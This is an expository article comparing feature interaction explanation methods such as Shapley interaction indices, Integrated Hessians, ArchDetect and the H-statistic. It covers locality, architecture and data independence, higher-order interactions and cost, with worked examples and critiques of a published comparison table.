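# Properties for comparing feature interaction explanation methods: locality, independence of architecture and data type, and higher-order interactions

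## What is a feature interaction, and what does explaining one involve?

A machine-learning model turns a set of inputs, called features, into an output. A feature may be a column of a table, a word, a sentence or a region of an image. Features interact when no sum of their separate effects can reproduce their joint effect on the output. Feature interaction explanation methods find groups of interacting features in a trained model and score them. They grew out of feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to an output. Some methods explain a single prediction, while others explain a model's behaviour over a whole data set. Some need a particular kind of neural network or data, and many only handle pairs of features.

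*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the idea of feature interaction to the 1840s, when John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran trials at the Rothamsted agricultural station that varied several factors at once. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher developed the analysis of variance, which tests for a joint effect of two factors by comparing group averages. The experimenters in these settings chose the factors and could write down the formula. Nobody can read the joint effects off a neural network's formula, so a method has to recover them from the trained model.

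In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. Scores for pairs of words explain this difference better than scores for single words, because a score for "not" alone cannot show that it reversed the meaning of "bad". In DistilBERT, the pair "not, bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie, not" and "movie, bad". DistilBERT was also more accurate on the validation set (about 91% against 82%), which is consistent with it handling negation better, though a single sentence cannot establish that negation is the reason.

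### Interaction as non-additivity

The definition in general use comes down to whether a function splits into a sum. As Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, state it, a function f contains an interaction among the features in a set I if and only if nobody can write f as a sum of functions, one for each feature in I, where each function leaves its own feature out:

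f(x) ≠ Σ fᵢ(x without xᵢ), summing over the features i in I.

For a model with two features, this means that no functions g and h satisfy f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂). The same test applies to three or more features, with one function per feature. In the regression formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂, the product term is the interaction. The other two terms are main effects, meaning the part of a feature's effect that does not depend on other features.

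Features can interact without being multiplied together. Tsang and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU is a function common in neural networks that returns its argument when positive and zero otherwise. This expression can't be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make an interaction, however, and x₁² + sin(x₂) has none because it is additive.

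Friedman and Popescu (2008) offer a more intuitive wording in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, in which two variables interact when the change in output from altering one depends on the value of the other. Gao and Sun (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Interaction Scores* with a small table of outputs. When x₂ = 0, the outputs for x₁ = 1, 2 and 3 are 100, 90 and 70; when x₂ = 1, they are 120, 110 and 90. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 for every value of x₁, so the table is additive. If the output for x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 were 130 instead of 90, raising x₂ would still add 20 when x₁ is 1 or 2 but would add 60 when x₁ is 3, so the effect of x₂ would depend on x₁.

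### Measuring it: baseline, masking and the value function

To apply this to one prediction one has to compare the output with a feature and without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the usual device is a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for image models and an all-zero word vector for text. Masking then means replacing chosen features by their baseline values and running the model again. If x is the input and x′ the baseline, the value function is

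v(S) = f(features in S from x, all others from x′),

that is, the model's output when one keeps only the features in the set S and masks the rest. With everything kept, v gives the ordinary prediction; v(∅), with nothing kept, is the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other definitions of v, such as averaging over many reference inputs or over inputs that agree with x on the kept features. Different definitions can give different scores for the same prediction, and which baseline makes sense depends on the kind of data.

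Two features then need four runs of the model. Write v(12) for the output with both kept. The effect of adding feature 1 while feature 2 is present is v(12) − v(2), and its effect while feature 2 is masked is v(1) − v(∅). Subtracting one from the other gives the pairwise difference:

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

If f is g(x₁) + h(x₂), each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the difference is zero. In Gao and Sun's altered table, with the top left cell as baseline and the bottom right as input, the difference is 130 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 40, which is how much the changed cell differs from its value in the additive table.

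Tsang and colleagues derive the same expression from calculus. The mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how the slope of f along x₁ changes as x₂ changes. For a smooth additive function it is zero everywhere, because the slope along x₁ does not depend on x₂. If the derivatives are replaced with finite steps of length h₁ along the first feature and h₂ along the second, the slope along x₁ is (v(12) − v(2))/h₁ with feature 2 present and (v(1) − v(∅))/h₁ with it masked. Subtracting the second slope from the first and dividing by h₂ gives the pairwise difference divided by h₁h₂. With small steps, this approximates the mixed derivative at a point. With the full step from baseline to input, the pairwise difference equals the mixed derivative of a smooth function integrated over the rectangle between the two. The pairwise difference is zero when a plane passes through the outputs at all four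 corners of that rectangle.

A non-zero difference proves that the features interact, but a zero difference doesn't rule out an interaction, because it covers only four points. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the four runs give 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, although the function is not additive. With the baseline at (−1, −1), the same model and input give 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.

There is a further complication once a model has more than two features, which is nearly always: the other features also have to be either kept or masked during the four runs. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on fast approximations of such scores, gives the general form, which adds a set S of other kept features to every term:

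v(S ∪ {1,2}) − v(S ∪ {1}) − v(S ∪ {2}) + v(S).

In "this movie was not bad", there are three words besides the pair "not, bad", so there are eight possible sets S. Each set gives one difference, and these differences can have different values. An interaction index is a formula that combines them into one score for the pair. Much of the variation among indices comes from which sets they include and how heavily they weight each.

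### The single-feature scores that interaction methods extend

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost or gain among players. For models the players are features. Put the features in a random order, unmask them one by one, and record how much the output moves when feature i arrives; the Shapley value of i is the average of that movement over all orders. As a formula, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write it as

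φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

summing over all sets S without i, with n the number of features. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the output minus the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their widely used SHAP framework for explaining single predictions on this value.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, works with slopes instead of masking. It moves from the baseline to the input along a straight line and accumulates the slope of the output with respect to each feature on the way:

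IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These scores are also complete. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral, whereas exact Shapley values need a number of model runs that grows exponentially with the number of features. But the method requires a model with gradients, which rules out tree ensembles.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the whole change in output, so any interaction must be included in the individual features' scores. For two features, the Shapley value φ₁ is v(1) − v(∅), the effect of feature 1 alone, plus half the pairwise difference. Integrated Gradients can divide the same interaction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Neither feature raises the output alone, and together they raise it by 1, so the whole change is interaction. The Shapley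 value gives each feature ½. Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁, the smaller one, because only x₁ limits the output along the straight line from baseline to input. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which is hard to dispute because a single-feature score cannot show that the effect was joint.

### The exclusive-or case

Shapley values for individual features can hide an interaction, as in the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. Let the input have both features on and the baseline both off. Then v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 0. In either ordering, the first feature raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. Each feature is first in half the orderings, so both Shapley values are 0, but the pairwise difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

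| Model of two on/off features | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Shapley value of each feature | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Average of the two | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| AND, 1 only if both are on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

Exclusive-or has the same Shapley values as a model that ignores its inputs, and AND has the same Shapley values as a plain average. The values in the last column differ within each pair.

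Janizek and colleagues trained a neural network on exclusive-or and found the same thing. With the all-off input as baseline, Integrated Gradients gave both features a score of 0 whether both were on or both were off. They then used their pairwise method, Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It returns a two-by-two grid with main effects on the diagonal and the interaction in the other two cells. For the all-off input, every cell was 0. For the all-on input, the main effects were +5.48 each and both interaction cells were −5.48. Each row sums to zero, which is that feature's Integrated Gradients score. The figure 5.48 depends on the scale of the network's output and on how the method divides effects between cells, but the signs match the hand calculation, in which each feature raises the output and the interaction cancels the increase.

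Exclusive-or is an extreme case, chosen because the cancellation is total. Oh (2026) provides some evidence on ordinary data in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, which labels features in individual predictions by how they act, for instance on their own, amplified by the other features, or made redundant by them. The predictions came from random forests on four tabular data sets, including medical insurance charges and California house prices. Where two features had nearly the same SHAP value, their labels differed in 45% to 57% of cases. The count covers only features with a clear-cut label, about a quarter of the total, so it does not give a rate for all features.

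### Reading an interaction score

An interaction score measures a departure from additivity, which is easy to confuse with a group's total contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bad" alone moves a review's score by −3, "awful" alone by −3, and both together by −4. The pairwise difference is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2. Both words are negative, but their interaction is positive because the second lowers the score by less than it would alone. Janizek and colleagues found this pattern in DistilBERT among the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie".

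Tsang and colleagues consider such a result unfit for an explanation because a reader expects "bad, awful" to count as negative. They use non-additivity only to detect which features belong together, and then score the group by v(I) − v(∅), which is −4 in the invented example. Janizek and colleagues reply that this is the group's total contribution, a different quantity, and that either may be of interest depending on the application. Their reply seems right, but it means that two methods can give opposite signs to the same pair without either being wrong.

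A negative sign also doesn't always mean that features are redundant. *TN-SHAP-G* gives the usual reading, in which the sign is positive for features that complement each other and negative for redundant ones, but Oh shows that the negative half fails in a simple case. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature is "high" above 0.5, and v is defined by averaging over random reference inputs. For an OR function with both features high, the pairwise difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and the features are redundant because either one is enough to make the output 1. For an AND function with only the first feature high, the difference is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 again, but here the low second feature prevents the first from having an effect, which is not redundancy. Distinguishing the two cases requires the separate terms as well as the total.

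### Interactions in the model and in the world

An interaction in this sense is a property of the model, not a correlation between features. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) stress this in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* with the function 3x₁x₂, where the two features interact even if they are statistically independent in the data. There is no interaction in x₁ + x₂, even if the features always rise and fall together.

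A model can contain interactions that do not exist in the process that produced the data. Oh fitted models to noisy samples of a purely additive function and scored all pairs of features with k-SII, an interaction index based on the Shapley value. Every pair scored zero on the true function, but the largest pair scores on the fitted models were 0.042 standard deviations of the output for a random forest, 0.038 for boosted trees and 0.012 for a neural network. These scores are small, but they came from interactions the models had learned, not from an error in the index.

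Larger interactions can also be due to chance in the sample. Gao and Sun trained two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of a French motor insurance data set and checked whether the second reproduced the interactions of the first. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for vehicle age and vehicle brand, the strongest pair, but only 3% for vehicle age and region, the fifth strongest. A method that reports the age and region interaction would describe the first model correctly but mislead an insurer who used it to set premiums.

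Correlation between features can also affect which interactions a model learns. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses a test case in which the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ and x₂ is correlated with x₃. Only x₁ and x₂ interact in that formula, but because x₃ carries much of the same information as x₂, a model fitted to the data may learn an interaction between x₁ and x₃ instead.

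Sarpong and Commey point out that attribution scores support causal claims only under assumptions about the data-generating process, which studies rarely state. Researchers who want to learn about the world from a model's interactions need evidence from outside the model. Janizek and colleagues, for example, trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The network learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which they confirmed against external data.

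## Which four properties are methods compared on, and how do they score?

The four properties come from an appendix to the article in which Janizek and colleagues introduced Integrated Hessians. Their 2020 preprint compares seven methods on these properties, and the 2021 journal version adds two more. They define the properties as follows:

- Local: the method works on individual predictions. A global method works over the entire data set.
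- Architecture agnostic: one can apply the method to any neural network architecture, meaning any arrangement of layers and connections.
- Data agnostic: one can apply the method to any type of data, whatever its structure.
- Higher-order interactions: the method can generate interactions between groups of more than two features.

Janizek and colleagues describe each property in a sentence or two and do not argue for these four over others. They say that whether a local or a global method is better depends on the task, although local methods are often more flexible because users can combine their results over a data set. A method that is not local is therefore not necessarily worse. For example, an insurer that wants to know how a pricing model treats age and region overall may prefer a global method. The other three properties can only widen the range of models, data types or groups of features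 that a method covers.

The table below gives each method's scores and a one-line description. A tick means the method has the property, a tilde means it partly has it, and a dash means it lacks it.

| Method | What it does | Local | Architecture agnostic | Data agnostic | Higher-order interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input Hessian | Takes second derivatives of the output at the input itself | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
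| Integrated Hessians (2020) | Applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Contextual Decomposition (2018) | Splits a network's internal signals into a part from the chosen features and a remainder | ✓ | ~ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neural Interaction Detection (2017) | Inspects the weights in a network's first layer | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Shapley interaction index (1999) | Averages a group's joint effect over all sets of other features | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
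| Shapley-Taylor index (2019) | Does the same with other weights, so that the scores add up to the output | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| ArchDetect (2020) | Squares the pairwise difference and averages it over two cases, with the other features all kept and all masked | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Group Expected Hessian (2019) | Combines second derivatives over many samples in a Bayesian neural network | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
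| Deep Feature Interaction Maps (2018) | Measures how one feature's attribution changes when another feature changes | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |

A Hessian is the grid of a function's second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of features. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number.

The Shapley-Taylor index and ArchDetect were added in 2021. ArchDetect is marked as having three of the four properties. Janizek and colleagues describe it as detecting pairwise interactions, so the property it lacks is support for higher-order interactions. Only the two Shapley indices are marked as having all four.

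Janizek and colleagues also used these properties to choose which methods to include in their experiments. They left out Group Expected Hessian, which is not architecture agnostic because it needs a Bayesian network, and Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which is not data agnostic because it needs features with only a few possible values, such as the letters of a DNA sequence. The preprint words this more clearly than the journal version, which calls the two methods "neither architecture nor data agnostic, respectively" and could be read to mean that each lacks both properties.

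### Where the marks contradict the text

Neural Interaction Detection has a tick for independence of architecture. Yet Janizek and colleagues write in the preprint's introduction that it applies only to feed-forward networks, in which signals pass straight from layer to layer. They say it does not apply to networks with convolutions (small filters that slide over an image or text), recurrent units (which process a sequence step by step) or self-attention (the core mechanism of transformers). The journal version contains both the tick and the restriction.

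Neural Interaction Detection gets a better mark for being architecture agnostic than Contextual Decomposition, even though it covers one kind of network and Contextual Decomposition covers three. Researchers had applied Contextual Decomposition to feed-forward networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, but it has only a tilde because nobody had adapted it to transformers. Under the stated definition neither method is architecture agnostic, and the tick for Neural Interaction Detection should be a dash, or at most a tilde. The error may have arisen because the benchmark used a three-layer feed-forward network, on which Neural Interaction Detection runs without difficulty.

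Group Expected Hessian has a tick for being local, but the introduction describes it as a way to explain global interactions, and according to the appendix it combines Hessians over many samples. Each of those Hessians belongs to a single input, but a Hessian at a single input is the Input Hessian, which has its own row. Without this tick, Group Expected Hessian would have only one of the four properties, which is that it works on any type of data.

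The table also fits poorly with the main claim for Integrated Hessians. In the abstract, Janizek and colleagues say that earlier methods are limited to particular architectures and that theirs is not. But six of the other eight methods in the table have the tick for architecture, and five still do after the correction to Neural Interaction Detection. The advantage of Integrated Hessians over the Shapley indices is instead that it needs less computation.

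The dash for ArchDetect is open to dispute. Tsang and colleagues designed it to find groups of any size, which it does by merging pairs that share a feature, but it does not test whether all the features in a merged group act jointly. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for example, features 1 and 2 interact and so do 2 and 3, so ArchDetect would put all three in one group. Yet the function has no three-way interaction, because it is a sum of one term without x₃ and one term without x₁. The dash is right if the fourth property requires evidence of a joint effect of three or more features.

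The sources agree that Integrated Hessians handles only pairs. Janizek and colleagues note that one could in principle apply Integrated Gradients to itself k times to score groups of k features, but they do not develop the idea. Tsang and colleagues consider the method intractable for larger groups. In the journal version, Janizek and colleagues leave higher orders to future research and expect them to be useful for images, where a single pixel means little. They also found that some word pairs in film reviews had interactions that made little intuitive sense. One explanation they offer is that the model had learned effects among larger groups of words, which pair scores cannot capture.

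### Why a tick is too coarse

Input Hessian and Integrated Hessians score the same on all four properties, although Janizek and colleagues built Integrated Hessians to correct failures of the Input Hessian. In their exclusive-or network, the output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero and the Input Hessian misses the negative interaction. Integrated Hessians finds it along the path from the baseline.

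The Input Hessian has a more general problem with networks that use ReLU. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the Input Hessian is zero whatever the network has learned. The method still gets a tick for architecture in the sense that it can be computed. But a user who reads "applicable to any architecture" would probably expect useful results too, and by that standard the Input Hessian fails. For Integrated Hessians, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they explain the network, without retraining it.

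Neural Interaction Detection, Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index all have the same tick in the table for being architecture agnostic, but their requirements differ. Neural Interaction Detection needs one particular kind of network. Integrated Hessians needs a network with usable second derivatives, which most networks have or can have once their activation functions are replaced. The Shapley interaction index needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models that are not neural networks.

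Data types raise a similar problem. Words are not numbers, so a model's output has no derivative with respect to a word. To explain text models, Janizek and colleagues compute Integrated Hessians for the components of each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) and add up the results. The tick for data type independence is fair, but text requires an extra step that the Shapley interaction index does not need.

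Whether an interaction is of higher order can depend on the choice of features. If each sentence in a document is a feature, an interaction between two sentences involves only a pair, and a method for pairs can find it. If each word is a feature, the same interaction may involve dozens of features. When a method lacks the fourth property, support for higher-order interactions, users can sometimes compensate by choosing larger features, but then they can't tell which words in the two sentences mattered.

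The most serious omission is cost. Janizek and colleagues discuss it a page later, where they count how many times each method must run the network to score all pairs of n features:

- Exact Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices: on the order of 2ⁿ · n² runs.
- Integrated Hessians with m steps along the path: on the order of m · n² runs.
- ArchDetect and Contextual Decomposition: on the order of n² runs.

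With 20 features and 50 steps, and ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 419 million runs for the exact indices, 20,000 for Integrated Hessians and 400 for ArchDetect. Storing and reusing outputs would reduce the first figure to 2²⁰, or about a million, which is the number of ways to keep or mask 20 features. But each further feature doubles that number, so the two methods with all four properties are the first to become impractical.

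Approximation makes the Shapley interaction index faster to compute, but not fast enough for networks with many features. In the preprint, Janizek and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 inputs to networks with 5, 50 and 500 features, estimating the index from 200 random samples. With 500 features the calculation still did not finish, and they estimated it would have taken 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was slower than the existing methods with few features but became faster than most of them as the number of features grew, because graphics processors can compute the entries of a Hessian in parallel. A column for running time would therefore need at least two entries per method, one for small inputs and one for large.

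Giving up generality can also save time. Oh found that a method made for tree ensembles computed exact interaction values ten to a hundred times faster than general methods. Such a method would score poorly in the table but would be the obvious choice for anyone whose model is a tree ensemble.

### Other criteria

The amount of computation becomes the main criterion in work on large language models, whose inputs can have hundreds or thousands of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) observe in *SPEX* that existing interaction indices handle only about 20 features because they consider every group up to a chosen size. An input of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The SPEX algorithm handles around 1,000 features by searching only for the few groups that matter. The computation it needs grows roughly with s · d · n, where s is the number of important interactions,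 d the size of the largest group and n the number of features. For an exhaustive method that considers groups of up to d features, computation grows at least as fast as nᵈ.

SPEX explains single predictions and needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Kang and colleagues applied it to words, sentences and regions of images, and it finds groups of more than two features. It would therefore have four ticks, exactly like the Shapley interaction index of 1999, although SPEX handles about fifty times as many features. That difference is a strong argument for adding scale to the list. However, the advantage depends on s being small, so it would shrink for a model whose output depended on a great many interactions.

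Tsang and colleagues focus more on the explanation the user sees. Their framework, Archipelago, combines ArchDetect with their total-contribution score. They list four qualities it should have, taken from earlier work on interpretability: coherence, simplicity, generality and truthfulness. Coherence means agreement with what people already believe, and it is their reason for separating detection from scoring. Merging overlapping groups keeps the explanation simple. For truthfulness, they rely on interactions, which they regard as the real cause of a prediction.

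Generality, in their sense, is in tension with locality. Archipelago scores a group with all other features masked, so the score does not depend on the rest of the input. In their example, "not very bad", the group "very, bad" gets the same score as it would after any other word, because "not" is masked. The score can be reused across inputs, but here it leaves out the word that reverses the meaning. If ArchDetect detects that "not" interacts with the other two words and groups all three, the score includes the reversal, so the quality of the explanation depends on the detection step.

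Coherence and truthfulness can also conflict. Suppose that an image model recognises boats by the water around them. A truthful explanation would highlight the water, which a user expecting the boat would find incoherent. Tsang and colleagues value coherence because users might otherwise think that a working model has failed, but this model does have a fault, and the incoherent explanation reveals it. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction for attribution methods, which can match human annotations perfectly while misdescribing a model that relies on something outside the annotated region. Agreement with human expectations is much weaker evidence that an explanation is correct than that people will accept it.

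Methods can also be compared by the form of their output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) sorts them by this, by the quantity they estimate and by whether they intervene on the model. Its central objection is that most methods report one number per group, which cannot separate what a feature contributes alone from what it shares with other features and what arises only when they act together. For example, the AND and OR functions both produced a pairwise difference of −0.25. On this criterion, the Shapley indices do no better than the methods with fewer ticks, because they also output a single number.

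Sarpong and Commey's survey of methods that score single features has a table of axioms with a separate mark for properties that hold only under certain conditions, which an appendix states. Another table in the survey covers three of the same practical questions in words. It describes path-based methods, the family in which Sarpong and Commey place Integrated Hessians, as local, specific to differentiable models and suited to continuous inputs. Janizek and colleagues give Integrated Hessians ticks under both "architecture agnostic" and "data agnostic". The two descriptions are compatible, because Janizek and colleagues consider only neural networks while the survey considers all models, and because word vectors turn text into continuous inputs. But a reader who saw only the table entries would think that they contradicted each other.

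They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies rather than methods. Three items specify the question: the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four specify the method: the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and the accuracy of any approximation, including random seeds. The remaining three concern evidence. A study should report a sanity check, such as whether randomising the model's weights changes the scores, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply. For an illustrative credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey use this last item to warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect.

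A user can consult the four properties in the 2020 table before choosing a method, to rule out those that cannot run on a given model or data set. The checklist is for deciding afterwards whether to trust a particular result. Sarpong and Commey propose it for single-feature scores. A version for interactions would need at least two more items: the largest group size that the method searched, and whether a group's score measures its departure from additivity or its total contribution.

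## Does the method explain one prediction or the whole model?

The argument for preferring local methods is that users can average the local scores over a data set to get a global score. How well this works depends on what global methods compute and what the averaging discards.

### What global methods compute

The best-known global measure for a pair of features is Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic. It uses partial dependence, which is the model's average output when one fixes some features and lets the others take the values they have in the data. Let F₁(x₁) be this average with feature 1 fixed and F₁₂(x₁, x₂) the average with both fixed, each shifted so that its mean over the data is zero. If the two features do not interact, F₁₂ equals F₁ + F₂. The statistic measures the departure from that sum:

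H² = Σ [F₁₂(x₁, x₂) − F₁(x₁) − F₂(x₂)]² / Σ F₁₂(x₁, x₂)²,

summing over the rows of the data. It is 0 when the joint effect is additive and 1 when the joint effect is pure interaction.

Functional ANOVA extends the same subtraction to groups of every size. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) writes the model as a constant, plus one component per feature, plus one per pair, and so on. Each component is the partial dependence of its features minus the components of all smaller groups of those features, so the component for features 1 and 2 is f₁₂ = F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂. If the features are statistically independent, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the output. Sobol indices are sums of these variances, often given as shares of the total variance.

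One of their example functions, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with independent standard normal features, makes the measures easy to compare. Each of the five terms is a component with variance 1, so the output has variance 5.

| Measure for features 1 and 2 | Terms it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H² | x₁x₂, as a share of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ | 1/3 |
| Variance share of the pair's own component | x₁x₂ | 1/5 |
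| Superset measure | x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ | 2/5 |
| Lower Sobol index | x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ | 3/5 |
| Upper Sobol index | everything except x₃ | 4/5 |

The two Sobol indices include main effects, so a high value for a pair is not evidence of an interaction. The H-statistic isolates the interaction but measures it only relative to the pair's own joint effect. In 10x₃ + 0.1x₁x₂, features 1 and 2 have an H² of 1, although their interaction accounts for about 0.01% of the output's variance. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* adds that nobody has established which values of H count as high.

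Correlated features cause problems for both approaches. Partial dependence combines feature values that never occur together in the data, where the model's output may be arbitrary. Correlated features also make the components correlated, so the components' variances no longer sum to the total variance of the model's output.

### Averaging local scores

Fumagalli and colleagues relate the two kinds of score. If a feature is masked by averaging over the data, the value of f₁₂ at one input is the pairwise difference for that input with all other features masked. If the features are independent, the variance of f₁₂ over the data is the corresponding global score.

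If f = x₁x₂ and the baseline is 0, the model outputs 0 whenever one feature is masked, so the pairwise difference is x₁x₂ itself. The interaction is +1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). If the data contain all four combinations of 1 and −1 equally often, the mean interaction is 0 even though the model contains only an interaction, but the mean magnitude is 1. With independent features, every functional ANOVA component has a mean of zero, so users have to average magnitudes or squares instead of signed values.

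Averaging the magnitude over inputs discards the sign of the interaction and the inputs at which it occurs. The functions x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ both have a mean magnitude of 1. So does 2x₁x₂x₃ if x₃ is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest, because with feature 3 kept, the interaction of features 1 and 2 has magnitude 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. A user who knows only the global score cannot tell these functions apart or recover the score for a particular input. The choice of average also matters, because the mean square is 1 for the first two functions and 2 for the third.

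Averaging works well for finding the strongest pairs, though. Oh tested three local methods on functions of eight features with known interactions, and on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to samples from those functions. After averaging over predictions, all three methods ranked the true pairs first in every case. The H-statistic did the same for the true functions and the random forests, but only 54% of its top-ranked pairs were true for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. A plausible cause is that it divides a pair's interaction by the pair's joint effect. Several of the eight features had no effect on the outcome, so the joint effect of two such features in a fitted model is a small error that may be mostly interaction.

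Averaging also reduced the effect of mistakes in individual explanations. On the fitted models, 94% to 95% of the top-ranked pairs from k-SII were true interactions when it explained single predictions, compared with 100% after averaging.

But averaged output scores are not enough for every global question. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish between how much features change a model's output and how much they reduce its error. A model may have learned a strong interaction that makes its predictions worse. That interaction would rank highly by output scores, and detecting the problem would require comparing the predictions with the true outcomes.

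### When a perfect global ranking fails locally

An experiment in a 2020 preprint by Janizek and colleagues shows that a good global ranking guarantees little about single inputs. They drew five independent features from a standard normal distribution and built two data sets in which all ten pairs interact. In the first, the outcome was a sum of products, 10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃ + 8x₁x₄ and so on, with coefficients shrinking to 1 in magnitude. In the second, the sum used the maximum or minimum of each pair instead of the product, as in 10 · max(x₁, x₂) − 9 · min(x₁, x₃).

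They trained a network with two hidden layers on each data set until it had an R² above 0.99. They then calculated the rank correlation between the known interactions and each method's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the global comparison, they averaged the magnitudes of the local scores over all samples. Because there were only five features, they could compute the Shapley interaction index exactly.

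| Method | Products, global | Products, local | Min/max, global | Min/max, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Input Hessian | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | not applicable | 0.878 | not applicable |
| Contextual Decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

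The Input Hessian scores a pair of features by the second derivative with respect to both, which for a product term is its coefficient at every input. The score is 10 for 10x₁x₂ and −9 for −9x₁x₃. The average magnitude of the product of two features is about 0.64 for every pair, so sorting pairs by the size of their coefficients gives the correct global order. At a single input, the contribution also depends on the feature values. If x₁ is 1 and both x₂ and x₃ are −1, the first term contributes −10 and the second +9, but the Input Hessian still gives +10 and −9, which reverses their order. Since the sign of each product varies independently of its coefficient, the local correlation is close to zero.

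The preprint's text calls this method "Inputs * Hessian", which would mean multiplying each second derivative by the two feature values. Doing so would have reproduced the true contributions almost exactly, so the 0.008 almost certainly comes from the second derivatives alone.

The low local correlations on minimum and maximum functions are harder to interpret. With a baseline of 0, a product is entirely interaction. A maximum also contains main effects, because raising x₁ tends to raise max(x₁, x₂) whatever x₂ is. If the two features are independent and standard normal, and masked features are averaged over the data, the interaction accounts for only about 15% of the variance of their maximum. Janizek and colleagues do not explain how they computed the "true interaction contribution" of such a term. If they used the value of the whole term, even an exact interaction score would have correlated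 with it at only about 0.4. The correlations of 0.313 and 0.271 may therefore be due to how the true contribution was computed as much as to the methods.

The global columns support the case for local methods. Neural Interaction Detection, the only global method in the test, ranked pairs globally less well than three local methods did when their explanations were averaged. But the Input Hessian also ranked all ten pairs perfectly in both data sets, so success at the global task is no evidence that a method explains single predictions correctly.

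### Local scores with global influences

Methods that explain one prediction can still depend on how the model behaves for other inputs. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for Shapley values with a model that uses a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. When x₆ is negative, features 3 and 4 have no influence on the output, but their Shapley values are generally not zero. This is because the calculation includes sets in which feature 6 is masked, and averaging over its possible values includes positive ones, for which the model uses features 3 and 4.

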